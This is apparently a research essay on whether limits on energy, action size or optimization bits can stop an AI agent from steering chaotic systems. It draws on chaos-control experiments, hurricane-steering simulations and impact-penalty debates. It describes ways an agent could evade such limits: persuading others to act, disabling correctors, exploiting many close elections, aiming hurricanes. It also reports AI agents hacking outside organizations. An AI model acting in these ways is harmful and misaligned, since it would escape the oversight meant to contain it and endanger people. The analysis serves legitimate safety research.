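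Even a single bit of information can have a large effect. Suppose the machine outputs a million-bit message only if the message's last digit matches a hidden bit. An agent that can't see the hidden bit fails half the time, which limits it to about 500,000 bits of optimization on average. An agent that can see it always succeeds and gives up only its choice of the last digit. Seeing that one bit therefore adds nearly 500,000 bits of optimization, and the gain grows with the length of the message.

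The two results are compatible because they use different standards for blind control. The forum conjecture compares the agent with a blind agent in the same situation, where the password could be anything. In Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any blind action could remove from *any* starting distribution, including one where the password happens to be the one the blind controller types.

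To apply the theorem, suppose that the machine writes its message over a register of a million random bits. A blind controller that happens to enter the right password removes a million bits of entropy from the register. ΔH_blind is therefore one million, and the limit for a controller that has observed the password is 1,000,050 bits. That controller also removes one million bits, which is within the limit.

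Touchette and Lloyd explain why ΔH_blind must cover more than the original starting distribution. An observation can leave the controller with a range of possibilities in which an action works much better than it would have at the start. If ΔH_blind covered only the original distribution, the locked machine would violate the theorem.

In the password example, the agent gets its million bits from a machine that somebody else built. It also has to know how the machine works, and the 50 bits don't include that knowledge. The world contains many such machines, including bank accounts and weapons systems. We can't conclude that an agent is harmless just because it has observed very little, since a short code may be all it needs to use one.

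### Could a rule cap the bits?

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can calculate the exact optimization power for the vast majority of real problems. He offers the measure as a standard for thinking about rougher methods. A safety rule needs a number that somebody can estimate and that tracks danger.

Bits track danger poorly because they measure how unlikely an outcome was, not how bad it is. If a city has a 4 percent chance of a hurricane in a given year, an agent that cares only whether a hurricane strikes needs 4.6 bits to make one certain. Typing a particular 100-character sentence takes about 475 bits, compared with random typing on a keyboard that has 26 letters and a space. A cap on bits low enough to stop the agent from causing the hurricane would also stop it from typing the sentence.

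A better base distribution removes part of this problem. Compared with a competent human writer's output, an ordinary sentence needs far fewer bits of extra optimization, so the cap can be much lower. Quantilizers apply this kind of cap to actions by choosing at random from the better actions of a trusted source. The designers must be able to sample from the source and have good reason to trust it. They must also accept that a harmful action the source takes fairly often needs only a few bits of optimization.

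The measure is good enough to distinguish steering from mere sensitivity in an agent acting freely in the world, but not to set a general limit. The storm example works because the outcomes, their chances and the agent's preferences are all given. An inspector would have to estimate all three, and a mistake in the base distribution alone could change the result from 10 bits to 1.

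## How small pushes steer a chaotic system

The storm examples only work if an agent can shift a storm with a tiny, well-timed disturbance. Its ability to do this depends on how fast the disturbance grows and how accurately the agent can predict the result. Researchers have steered simple chaotic systems with small pushes since 1990, in simulations and in the laboratory. In 2026, two groups tried related methods on simulated hurricanes.

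### The price of a smaller push

Suppose an agent pushes a system by a distance d and wants to shift its later state by a much larger distance D. The gap between the pushed and unpushed paths grows as d·e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. The agent therefore has to push this far in advance:

T = ln(D/d) / λ

The usual test case is the Lorenz system, three equations that Lorenz published in 1963 as a very simple model of convection. Its state circles one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular intervals. Its λ is about 0.906 per unit of model time, so making a push a thousand times smaller adds only ln(1,000)/0.906, or about 7.6 time units, to the wait.

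Hitting a target is harder than causing a large change. The agent has to know where the system was heading without the push, and any error in that forecast grows as fast as the push does. Let ε be the error at the moment of the push. By the time the push has grown from d to D, the error has grown to ε·D/d. To land within a distance r of the target, the agent needs

ε < d·r/D

The table shows both formulas applied to an agent whose goal is to shift the Lorenz system by 10 units and bring it within 1 unit of the target.

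| Size of the push | Time needed | Largest error the agent can afford |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.6 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 15.2 | 0.000001 |
| 0.00000001 | 22.9 | 0.000000001 |

Each row adds the same amount of time but requires the agent to know the state a thousand times more accurately, which is about ten more bits for each quantity it measures. The formula assumes a perfect model and no further disturbances, so real conditions are less favourable. The effect of a gust of wind after the push also grows, though for less time.

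An agent that can keep measuring and pushing doesn't have to get the first push right. Suppose it wants to keep the system on a path that the system could follow by itself. It measures the state with an error of ε and corrects the path every τ time units. Between corrections, the remaining error grows to ε·e^(λτ), so the agent needs pushes of about

d = ε·e^(λτ)

With a measurement error of 0.001, an agent that corrects the Lorenz system at every time unit needs pushes of about 0.0025. Correcting it every five units takes pushes of about 0.09. If the agent waits ten units, the formula gives 8.6, roughly half the sideways distance between the centres of the two wings, so the agent has lost control. It can keep its pushes small by measuring more accurately or reacting sooner.

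### Waiting for the right moment

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to control a chaotic system without knowing its equations. Such a system typically contains infinitely many periodic orbits, which are paths the system would repeat forever if it were exactly on them. These orbits are unstable, so the system passes close to one, drifts away and later passes close to another. The operator chooses an orbit with useful behaviour, waits for the system to come near it, and makes small adjustments to keep it there.

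The method records the state once per cycle, so the simplest periodic orbit appears as a single point. Let x be the system's distance from that point in the unstable direction. Each cycle multiplies this distance by a factor u, whose size is greater than 1. The operator can also change a setting, such as a voltage, by a small amount p, which moves the point itself by g·p. The distance after the next cycle is then

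x′ = gp + u(x − gp)

Setting x′ to zero gives the adjustment the operator needs:

p = ux / ((u − 1)g)

The operator can estimate x, u and g from recordings of the system. Once the system's distance from the orbit in the unstable direction is zero, its own motion brings it to the orbit, and the operator can return the setting to normal.

If the operator may change the setting only slightly, the system has to come very close before the method can work. Ott and colleagues calculated that the average wait grows as a power of 1/p_max, where p_max is the largest change allowed. The exponent is

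γ = 1 + ln|u| / (2 ln(1/|s|))

where s is the factor by which distances shrink in the stable direction. They checked this in simulations of the Hénon map, a pair of equations that produces chaos, using 128 random starting states for each limit. The average waits followed the predicted trend, with some scatter.

In this test, u is about −1.92 and s about 0.16, so γ is about 1.18. Making the limit ten times stricter multiplies the wait by about 15, and making it a thousand times stricter multiplies it by about 3,400. This is a much larger increase than the 7.6 time units in the Lorenz calculation, because the operator doesn't use chaos to reach the orbit and has to wait for the system to arrive there by chance.

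The method also keeps the system on the orbit when there is noise, as long as the noise stays below a certain size. Rare, larger disturbances can knock the system off, and the operator then has to wait for it to return. The pushes are only relatively small, however. In the simulations with noise, the operator could change a setting of 1.29 by as much as 0.2, or about 15 percent.

Physical tests followed within months. Experimenters held a real chaotic system on orbits that repeated after one or two cycles, and switched between them at will, without any equations for the system. *The control of chaos*, a later review by Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), lists successful experiments on a magnetic ribbon, electronic circuits, lasers, chemical reactions and a rabbit heart. It describes control of patterns that spread through space, as turbulence does, as an open question.

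### Feedback in place of prediction

The 1990 method predicts one cycle ahead, since it needs u to calculate where the system will go next. A second method that Boccaletti and colleagues describe uses no forecast while it is running. It applies a force

F(t) = K·(x(t − T) − x(t))

where x(t) is the present reading, x(t − T) is the reading from a time T earlier, and K sets the strength of the force. If T matches the period of an unstable orbit, the force pushes the system towards repeating what it did one period ago. Once the system repeats exactly, the two readings are equal and the force falls to zero.

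The device only has to store old readings and subtract. But somebody must first learn the orbit's period and choose a suitable K, which an adaptive version of the method can do automatically. The device also can't use this formula to reach a state that isn't on a repeating path.

This kind of feedback fails if the system changes faster than the equipment can measure it and respond, because each push arrives too late. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, dealt with this by calculating the push one or more cycles before applying it, and tested the approach in simulations of the Hénon map. A slow controller can therefore compensate by predicting further ahead.

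### Aiming for a distant state

Waiting for chance to bring the system to its target is often impractical, and a method called targeting avoids most of the wait. The states an agent could reach with one small push start very close together, but chaos spreads them apart exponentially until some reach the target. The agent works out which push leads there and makes that one.

*Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990) describes a method for steering a chaotic system to a chosen state with a small change to one setting. It gives a formula for the time needed, which simulations confirmed, and reports that the method still works with a little noise or small errors in the model. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended targeting to a simulated double rotor that receives regular kicks. This system has two positive Lyapunov exponents, which means that errors grow in two independent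 directions. Targeting could reach the chosen states in as few as 12 steps on average, while the system typically needed 10,000 or more without it.

Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) ran the first physical test, described in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*. They reported using small disturbances to move an experimental system rapidly from an arbitrary starting state to any desired state it could reach. This is direct evidence that people can use sensitivity to control a physical system. But they could record and study the laboratory system's behaviour beforehand, and far more can go wrong in the atmosphere.

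### Keeping the Lorenz system on one wing

Several groups have used the Lorenz system as a stand-in for weather that switches between a harmless pattern and a dangerous one. In a control simulation experiment, one simulation represents nature, and a controller uses forecasts and observations to try to steer it. The aim is usually to keep the state on one wing of the Lorenz attractor.

In *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength*, Liu, Huang and Lall built a controller that acts only when the system is locally unstable. At each step, it estimates how fast small differences in the current state would grow. If the growth rate exceeds a threshold, it generates 50 slightly different forecasts, picks one at random, and searches for the weakest series of pushes that would keep that forecast within set bounds over the next ten steps. After one step, it checks the new state and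 starts again.

Over 2,000 steps, or 20 time units, the uncontrolled system switched wings many times. The controlled system received pushes at 201 of those steps and stayed on one wing throughout. Most pushes were smaller than 0.5, and nearly all used less than 0.03 percent of the system's "energy", meaning the sum of its squared coordinates. Squaring makes the pushes look smaller than they are, since 0.03 percent of the energy corresponds to a push about 1.7 percent as large as the state itself.

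Control took much more energy when Liu and colleagues started the system near the boundary between the wings. Early pushes often exceeded 1.0, and their share of the energy rose above 0.5 percent. Waiting for stronger signs of instability reduced the number of pushes but increased the total energy they used. The controller did best when it acted just as small gaps began to grow, or slightly before.

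The simulation included noise, so the controller could not predict the next state exactly. But at each step the "real" state came from the same set of simulated futures that the controller used for its forecasts, so the controller faced random errors but not the systematic errors of a wrong model. Liu and colleagues list a 2002 paper by Hoffman among the applications of chaos control to weather and climate, where model errors are unavoidable.

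### Moving Hurricane Sandy

Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, propose steering real storms in this way. They suggest changing the surrounding winds that carry a hurricane along instead of trying to weaken the storm. An earlier American programme, Project Stormfury, tried to weaken hurricanes by cloud seeding, releasing particles that make cloud water freeze or fall as rain. Huang, Liu and Lall call its results inconclusive.

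The most detailed test of the proposal is a simulation of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into New Jersey in October 2012. In *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, Huang (2026) used Aurora, an AI weather model trained on past records. Huang changed the temperature and humidity at a few places seven days before the end of the forecast, then compared the storm's final position with its position in an unchanged run.

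To choose the places in the Caribbean, Huang calculated a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which measures how fast parcels of air that start near a given point separate over a fixed period. At the three chosen sites, the exponent was between 1.47 and 1.62 per day, so the distance between neighbouring parcels would grow four- or fivefold each day. As a control, Huang applied the same changes at five sets of random sites.

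| Simulated change | Location | Distance Sandy moved after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of vapour freezes within 300 km of each site | Three sensitive Caribbean sites | 361 km |
| Same | Random Caribbean sites, average of five sets | 98 km |
| Same, but within 100 km | Three sensitive Caribbean sites | 18 km |
| 30% of vapour freezes within 300 km | Three sensitive Caribbean sites | 121 km |
| 10% of vapour freezes within 300 km | Three sensitive Caribbean sites | 9 km |
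| Broad warming, 2.5°C at its centre | 25 Pacific sites tested one at a time, average | 168 km |
| Same | Three Pacific sites along one line of longitude | 508 km |

Choosing sensitive sites made the push 3.7 times as effective as choosing at random. The best random set moved the storm 135 km, and one of its sites happened to lie almost on top of a sensitive site. After five days, the push at the sensitive sites had displaced the storm by only 36 km. Sandy then reached a region where a small difference in position determined which way it turned, and two days later the displacement was 361 km.

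In the Pacific, the same measure of sensitivity failed to identify the best sites. Pushes at sites with high exponents moved Sandy by only about 100 km, less than the average for the 25 test sites. Pushes at the best sites started a large atmospheric wave that reached the storm at the right time, and Huang found those sites by trying a grid of locations in the model. Knowing where the air is locally most sensitive therefore can't replace forecasting the whole path from push to storm.

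The pushes were small only compared with the atmosphere. At the three Caribbean sites, they warmed the air by 13 to 21°C, depending on altitude. If each entire disc warmed by about 17°C throughout the affected layer, the heat would total roughly 3 × 10¹⁹ joules, about 5 percent of the energy humanity uses in a year. The freezing vapour would supply this heat, but the operators would still have to seed about 850,000 square kilometres. The operational seeding campaigns that Huang cites for comparison cover 1,000 to 10,000 square kilometres and raise rain or snowfall there by 5 to 15 percent. At the more realistic rate of 10 percent freezing, Sandy moved only 9 km.

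Huang measured how far the storm moved, not how close it came to a chosen destination. In the main Caribbean and Pacific runs, the storm headed out to sea, which would have spared New Jersey. But the Caribbean sites were chosen for their sensitivity, not for the direction in which they would send the storm. The results are therefore better evidence that some places are sensitive than that an agent could choose where a storm lands.

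The forecast-error formula shows how much harder that would be. We can treat the 36 km displacement on day five as the push and the 361 km displacement on day seven as its result. An agent would then need to forecast Sandy's position on day five to within 36 × 100/361, or about 10 km, to place the storm within 100 km of a target. Aurora's average error in forecasting tropical cyclones is 20 to 60 km after only one to three days. The simulation avoided this problem because Aurora produced both the forecast and the "reality", so the forecast error was zero. An agent could reduce the problem by measuring the storm again and adding more pushes, which Huang suggests as a next step.

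Aurora may also misrepresent how the smallest disturbances grow, as the AI model Pangu did in Selz and Craig's experiment. Its training period included Sandy, and it doesn't explicitly enforce physical conservation laws. Tests in a physics-based model would therefore be a useful check on the distances in the table.

In two other Aurora simulations reported in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, pushes made the extreme cold of the 2021 Texas freeze about 10°C milder and reduced the moisture flow in an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air, by about 5 percent. *Instability-Aware Perturbations of Extreme Events in an AI Weather Foundation Model* (Liu, Huang and Lall, 2026) also reports that pushes upstream reduced an atmospheric river's peak strength at landfall and slowed the build-up of rain.

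Physical experiments have shown much less. According to Huang and colleagues, field experiments in 2017 gave the first unambiguous evidence of every step from the release of silver iodide to snow on the ground. This confirms one way to push the atmosphere, but nobody in these studies has steered a real storm.

### Searching for a worse hurricane

Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, came closer to testing deliberate steering, although they wanted to study possible disasters rather than control the weather. They started with Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north to Canada in 2022, and searched for a slightly different starting state that would send it into the American coast near Sandy's landfall. Their search minimized a score of the form

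J = (h − h*)² + αS + βN

Here h is the height of a low-level pressure surface at the target location, which falls when an intense storm is there, and h* is the very low height the optimization aims for. S is the average squared change to the starting state, N measures abrupt changes in the first hour of the forecast, and α and β are the weights on S and N. The αS term works like an impact penalty on the push itself.

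The search used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with learned components. The model is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a slight change to each starting value would affect the score. Each of the 1,000 rounds ran a two-day forecast, then adjusted the starting values to lower the score. The early rounds moved the storm from Nova Scotia to the target, and the later ones strengthened it.

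In the resulting forecast, Fiona turned west and reached the target with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals (hPa). Lower pressure means a stronger storm. Sandy's minimum was 940 hPa, and Fiona's in the unchanged forecast was 976 hPa. With a penalty five times as strong, the search still found a storm about as intense as Sandy. It also succeeded with four other hurricanes, whose pressures at the target ranged from 922 to 936 hPa.

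For comparison, Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts of Fiona with random temperature changes of about the same average size. None came close to the storm that the search had found. A random change therefore probably has less than a 0.3 percent chance of success, so the result required more than 8 bits of optimization power compared with random changes. The comparison isn't exact, because the search could also change the winds and air pressure, but it is good evidence that the direction of a push can matter far more than its size.

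The search also shows where steering a storm might work best. Changing only the hurricane's starting state hardly affected its path, while changing only its surroundings produced a 954 hPa storm near the target. With only 12 hours available, the changes found by the search no longer turned Fiona and instead created a second storm at the coast. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes a related search in another AI weather model, FuXi, for the starting error that would grow most in a forecast of Typhoon Chanthu. That error shifted the typhoon's path west and included wind changes about 600 km from its core and as far away as western China. So a search for the most damaging forecast error can also show where a push would have the largest effect.

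No known technology could make the changes that Hakim and Agrawal's search found, which extended across a large region and produced a mass of cold air close to the record for the time of year. The model also used a grid too coarse to represent the hurricane's core, and its unaltered simulation of Fiona was much weaker than the real hurricane. Hakim and Agrawal partly tested for model error by putting the altered starting state into two finer versions of NeuralGCM with separately trained components. In both, the storm still arrived within one grid cell of the original result, at 927 and 929 hPa. Those versions share much of their design, so agreement with an unrelated model would be stronger evidence.

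### The dispute over limits

Jeffrey Heninger, who studied chaos for AI Impacts, argues that it limits what any intelligence can do. Making the initial measurement ten times more precise extends a forecast by only a fixed amount, 2.5 time units in the Lorenz system. Quantum uncertainty also prevents perfect measurement, so even unlimited computing power cannot extend the forecast forever. Heninger thinks the same limit might make people harder to manipulate, if chaos in the brain makes some of their behaviour impossible to predict. Researchers don't yet know whether the brain as a whole is chaotic enough for this.

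The writer Gwern Branwen replies that an agent can often control a system without predicting its chaotic parts, either by avoiding them or by damping them. In pinball, nobody can forecast a ball's path through many bounces, but a skilled player tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. Similarly, an agent asked to protect a city from floods could build a barrier that works in any storm instead of steering each storm.

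Gwern also argues that speed, prediction and force can substitute for one another. The correction formula, d = ε·e^(λτ), makes this precise for one simple kind of control. A faster agent has a smaller τ, an agent with better knowledge has a smaller ε, and a stronger agent can make a larger correction d.

This answers part of Heninger's argument. His ceiling applies to an agent that pushes once and can't make corrections afterward. It doesn't prevent an agent from controlling a system indefinitely if the agent can measure and correct it before errors grow too large. One forum commenter claimed that even a tiny influence can control a chaotic system as far into the future as one likes, if the measurements and model are accurate enough. Under the formula's assumptions that is right, but only if the agent can keep acting and new disturbances between corrections stay small enough for its pushes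 to correct.

The atmosphere may not meet those conditions, because errors in it can grow in an enormous number of independent directions and a controller has to deal with every one that affects its goal. Heninger's argument therefore remains strong for goals such as choosing the exact path of a storm months ahead, but it is weaker for goals that an agent can reach by continual adjustment, including many ordinary forms of power over people. As another commenter pointed out, people already manipulate one another without anything like a complete forecast of a brain.

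A different objection is that other agents can correct a small push before it grows large. Suppose another agent reverses any departure larger than s. A push of size d reaches that size after a time ln(s/d)/λ, and that agent then cancels it. Making the push smaller only delays the correction. The agent doesn't need to know who made the push, or even that anyone did.

This limits steering more in some settings than in others. A company that checks its accounts each week may undo a small interference, but nobody returns a diverted hurricane to its original path. The agent could keep pushing, disable whatever corrects its pushes, or set up another system to continue the steering. Each of these requires more sustained influence than a single nudge and may give people more chances to notice. People could also make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on random numbers that the agent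 can't predict or influence.

### How much foresight steering needs

The experiments support a narrower version of the claim that steering requires foresight. To reach a chosen distant outcome with one small, early push, an agent needs an accurate forecast that extends to that outcome. The targeting experiments and the search for a worse Fiona both relied on this kind of knowledge, either from a model or from earlier observations.

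Repeated pushes require much less prediction. The controller kept the Lorenz system on one wing for 2,000 steps while predicting only ten steps ahead, and the delayed-feedback device made no predictions at all. People had already done some of the planning by choosing the bounds for the controller and measuring the orbit's period for the delayed-feedback device. A device can therefore steer towards a long-term result without representing that result, if its designers or its training have given it a rule that leads there.

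A short planning horizon would rule out a single, well-aimed push more reliably than repeated pushes. To judge how much control an agent with this limit still has, its designers would also need to know how quickly it can observe the effects of its actions, how often it can act, and whether anyone else is correcting the same system.

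## Why limits on the size or energy of actions do not bound steering

An inspector can measure how hard an agent pushes far more easily than how far ahead it plans. That makes a size limit attractive. It permits an action a only if

s(a) ≤ S

where s(a) is the force, energy or physical change that the action involves, and S is a threshold that the designers choose. The threshold can apply to each action or to the total over a whole task. Amodei and colleagues have a total in mind when they suggest giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. They warn that the result may depend heavily on how the designers describe the world. A spinning fan counts as unchanging if the description records its speed, and as constantly changing if it records the position of its blades. Energy looks like a safer choice, since people already agree on how to measure it.

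### Charging an agent for energy

In the 2012 forum discussion of reduced impact, one commenter proposed a price on energy in place of a threshold. The example was an AI that wants to make paperclips. Its score would be the value of its paperclips minus a charge for the negentropy it spends, which roughly means usable energy:

U = F(n) − G(E)

Here n is the number of paperclips and E is the energy used. Each further paperclip adds less to F than the last one did, and each further unit of energy adds more to the penalty G. At some point, making another paperclip would add more to G than to F, and the AI stops.

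For illustration, let F(n) = 100√n and G(E) = E²/100, and suppose each paperclip takes one unit of energy. The AI then stops at about 184 paperclips.

Another commenter asked whose energy use the AI would be penalized for. If the penalty counts all energy used in the universe, the AI will stop making paperclips but take over the universe to keep everybody else from using energy. If it counts only energy from one supply, the AI can steal from another, or arrange for other people to make paperclips with resources the penalty doesn't count.

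The first commenter wanted to penalize the AI for its own thinking and movement but not for other people's. An AI that isn't penalized for what others do has less reason to control them. But it also incurs very little penalty for persuading them. Suppose the AI can get a factory to make paperclips by sending messages, using a thousandth of the energy it would need to make them itself. With the same F and G, it stops at about 1.84 million paperclips instead of 184, while its own energy use rises only tenfold.

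### Choosing between equally small actions

Even a perfect measurement of energy use would not detect most steering, because the agent steers by choosing among actions that may all be the same size. Suppose an agent runs a ventilation system and starts a fan twenty times a day. Each time, it can start the fan now or one second later, using the same energy either way. Twenty such choices give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible schedules. A size limit that permits one of them permits them all. A penalty on energy use doesn't help either, because it is the same for every schedule and cancels out when the agent compares them, as the maximal impact penalty did.

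If each schedule leads to a different outcome and the agent knows which, it can pick its favourite. Choosing at random would produce that outcome less than once in a million attempts, so the agent gains 20 bits of optimization power over random choice. More generally, an agent that chooses T times among k options can gain at most

T · log₂ k

bits, apart from luck. The threshold S does not appear in this formula. It matters only if it reduces the number of options.

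Even when a limit on action size leaves an agent fewer actions to choose from, it reduces steering only modestly. Suppose a motor can push at 1,048,576 different strengths, which gives the agent 20 bits of choice per push. A limit about a thousand times stricter leaves 1,024 strengths, or 10 bits, so the agent can make up the difference by pushing twice. This assumes that neighbouring strengths still have different effects, which random disturbances may prevent.

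Imperfect knowledge still helps the agent. Suppose each of the twenty choices is a fork in the road, only one route leads to the target, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of picking the wrong branch at each fork. It reaches the target 12 percent of the time, more than 100,000 times as often as an agent choosing at random. In the XOR model of the hurricane, the same error rate on twenty other bits would give the agent a 50.6 percent chance of getting the outcome it wants, barely better than a coin toss. Errors matter less at the forks because the agent makes every choice itself.

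Designers could limit T and k directly. An oracle that may answer only one question, with "yes" or "no", can steer by at most one bit, but this does not limit the damage it can do. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a button that cuts off the electricity to a million houses, where the choice to press it or not is one bit. They were discussing whether to penalize an agent for "empowerment", a measure of how precisely it can control its surroundings. In their opposite example, somebody writes down everything an agent does, so the agent has maximum empowerment even though its actions may change little besides the notes.

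### The energy cost of a decision

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information:

E_min = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, is enough for some 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

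Real chips use far more energy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) collects typical figures for the standard type of computer chip.

| Operation | Energy in joules | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit at Landauer's minimum | 3 × 10⁻²¹ | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Switching a logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ |
| One low-precision arithmetic operation | 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 7 × 10¹² |
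| Sending a bit across a chip | 6 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10¹² |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| Sending a bit off the chip | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |

An arithmetic operation on these chips uses about 50 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. But even the least efficient operation in the table takes little energy compared with any physical task. A message of 1,000 characters contains about 8,000 bits, so sending it off the chip takes at most 8 × 10⁻⁸ joules. The energy needed to lift the apple could send more than 12 million such messages off the chip. Carrying them across a network takes more energy, but the network's owners supply that energy.

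An energy limit cannot separate harmless messages from dangerous ones, because two messages of equal length take the same energy to send, whether they contain a recipe or an instruction to transfer money. Likewise, a chip can use the same amount of energy to draw a cartoon as to plan a burglary.

An energy limit on computation might still restrict planning, because searching through possible actions uses energy. Suppose the ventilation agent tests all 1,048,576 schedules, and each test takes a trillion arithmetic operations. At the efficiency in the table, the arithmetic uses about 160,000 joules, enough to bring half a litre of water to the boil. With forty choices instead of twenty, there are about a trillion schedules, and testing them all would take roughly 46,000 kilowatt-hours, so a modest energy limit would prevent that search.

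However, an agent often doesn't need to try every combination. If the effects of the forty choices simply add up, it can test the two options for each choice separately, which takes 80 tests and about 12 joules. The energy limit blocks the exhaustive search but allows this one, although both find the same schedule.

Better hardware also allows more computation within the same energy limit. According to *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. At that pace, a fixed energy limit would permit about 80 times as much computation after ten years. Ordinary processors cannot improve forever, because they discard information, and Landauer's minimum applies to every discarded bit. For example, a gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1 loses information whenever it outputs 0, since three different pairs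 of inputs give that result. A computer could get below the minimum by using only reversible operations, whose inputs it can reconstruct from their outputs. So a safety rule cannot rely on physics to fix how much computation a given amount of energy allows.

### Amplifiers the agent didn't build

The energy an agent uses is also a poor measure of the energy it can release. Pressing the button in Amodei and colleagues' example might take one newton over three millimetres, or 0.003 joules. If each of the million houses were using one kilowatt, the press would stop the delivery of a billion joules every second. A penalty on the whole grid's energy use would even fall because of the blackout.

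*high impact from low impact*, a forum post, describes an amplifier that people would want an agent to use. Two AIs aim a laser that can destroy an approaching asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each assumes that the other's signal will arrive scrambled. Each therefore expects the laser to miss no matter what number it sends, and concludes that sending the correct one will have little impact. Both numbers arrive intact, and the laser destroys the asteroid.

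The post proposes this as a way to get one large, useful effect from low-impact agents, but concedes that either AI might build a helper that behaves well only if the assumption is true. The example also shows that two small impacts can combine into an enormous one, so limiting each agent's impact separately doesn't limit their combined impact. Sending the correct coordinates also takes no more energy than sending the wrong ones.

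Computer networks give an agent access to many amplifiers at once. In 2026, AI agents breached outside organizations through network actions alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluators at METR, describes a multi-day hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists further attempts on outside websites. No limit on physical force would have stopped those agents, though a tight limit on their computing energy might have.

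### Counting the change in the world instead

Designers could try to limit the size of an action's consequences instead of the size of the action. Two thought experiments that researchers use to test impact penalties show how this fails. In both, an agent must cool a data centre on a planet with chaotic weather.

In the first one, the agent can run an ordinary cooling system or bring on a new ice age, which would cool the building more efficiently. Both eventually displace the air by about the same amount, so a limit on molecular displacement has to permit both or forbid both. This version is fairly simple to fix, because an ice age changes the average temperature of whole regions and an ordinary cooling system does not.

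The hurricane version is harder to repair. The total number of hurricanes stays roughly the same whatever the agent does. Ordinary cooling changes where some of them strike, and they happen to hit empty land of little value. The agent could instead aim hurricanes at industrial countries until they can no longer emit the greenhouse gases that make the data centre harder to cool. Counting hurricanes or adding up their energy gives the same result in both cases. To distinguish the two, a measure has to account for where the storms strike and what is there.

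Both cases assume the agent can control the weather in a way nobody has demonstrated. They still test the rule fairly, because if the rule works only when the agent cannot aim a hurricane, the protection comes from that inability rather than from the limit on size.

### Many close calls

Armstrong and Levinstein accept that a low-impact agent may sometimes cause a large change by accident, as in their story of the breakfast that decides an election. Under their definition, an action certainly has a low impact if a chaotic and unpredictable process absorbs the difference it makes. They also expect the agent's limited foresight to help separate small, inadvertent effects from the larger, deliberate ones that designers want to prevent.

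This works well for one breakfast. A researcher who uses the story as a test case worries about an agent that may influence many close calls. Each decision might look excusable on its own, but together they would let the agent push important features of the world in whatever direction it favours.

The strength of this effect depends on how well the agent can predict which outcomes will be close. Suppose an agent can shift the margin by 0.1 percentage points in each of 1,000 elections, and the margins follow a bell curve centred on a tie, with a standard deviation of 10 points. In about four of these elections, the agent's candidate would otherwise lose by less than 0.1 points, so its help changes the winner.

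An agent that can't tell which elections will be close must interfere in all 1,000 to gain those four. If it could forecast each margin to well within 0.1 points, it would need to interfere in only those four, which would take 1/250 as much energy. Opinion polls are far less accurate than that, but other close decisions are easier to recognize, such as a committee vote with ten members on each side and one undecided.

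A total budget on energy or impact therefore pushes the agent to find the moments when a small action has the most effect, since the limit leaves only the actions for which good aim matters most. In another forum discussion, a commenter pointed out that an AI, unlike a human, might cause butterfly effects on purpose, and could channel its influence through them if the penalty didn't cover them.

### Forbidding useful work

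Size limits also stop much harmless work. The cooling system of a 10-megawatt data centre must remove 864 billion joules of heat every day. An energy limit that permits this would have to be lowered by a factor of about 10¹⁹ to stop a 1,000-character message, and it would then also stop nearly everything else, including whatever the designers built the agent to do.

Energy can be a misleading measure even of ordinary physical danger. A kilogram of bread contains more than twice as much chemical energy as a kilogram of TNT, but TNT is more dangerous because it releases its energy almost instantly. Designers could instead limit power, the rate at which energy flows, but many useful machines also need a lot of power.

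A limit on each action and a limit on the total have different weaknesses. If the limit applies only to each action, an agent can carry a tonne of explosives across a city one gram at a time. A total budget prevents that but can run out at a bad moment. In another test case for impact penalties, an agent has nearly finished building a nuclear power plant. The plant will soon start operating but still lacks the safety features that would keep radiation from escaping. If the agent has used up its budget, it obeys the limit by doing nothing, and the plant contaminates its surroundings.

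Designers can avoid some of these problems by setting a separate limit for each task and each machine. The data-centre agent could have a large allowance for cooling and almost none for anything else, which would let it do its job without being able to start an ice age. It could still steer events by choosing when to start the fans.

### What size limits do well

The best argument for size limits is that much of the feared damage is crude. The enchanted brooms in the Sorcerer's Apprentice are only trying to fill the cauldron, and they cause a flood by carrying too much water. With a budget of 10,000 joules, they could lift about a tonne of water by one metre before the flood stopped growing. Machines that copy themselves need energy and materials for every copy, and an oracle that seeks vast computing resources to become more certain of its answers needs electricity to run them. Limiting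 the energy and materials available to these systems stops them even if nobody understands their goals.

A size limit is also easy to enforce from outside. A fuse cuts the current whatever the agent believes or intends. Unlike an impact penalty that the agent calculates with its own world model, a fuse doesn't get weaker when the agent learns more physics. But a fuse covers only one power supply, so the designers also have to stop the agent from using somebody else's electricity, which is as much a computer security problem as an energy problem.

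The third argument is based on noise. If chaos makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, as AI Impacts argues, no agent can aim a push that depends on them. Designers could use this by setting a size limit that keeps every push well below the disturbances the agent cannot measure.

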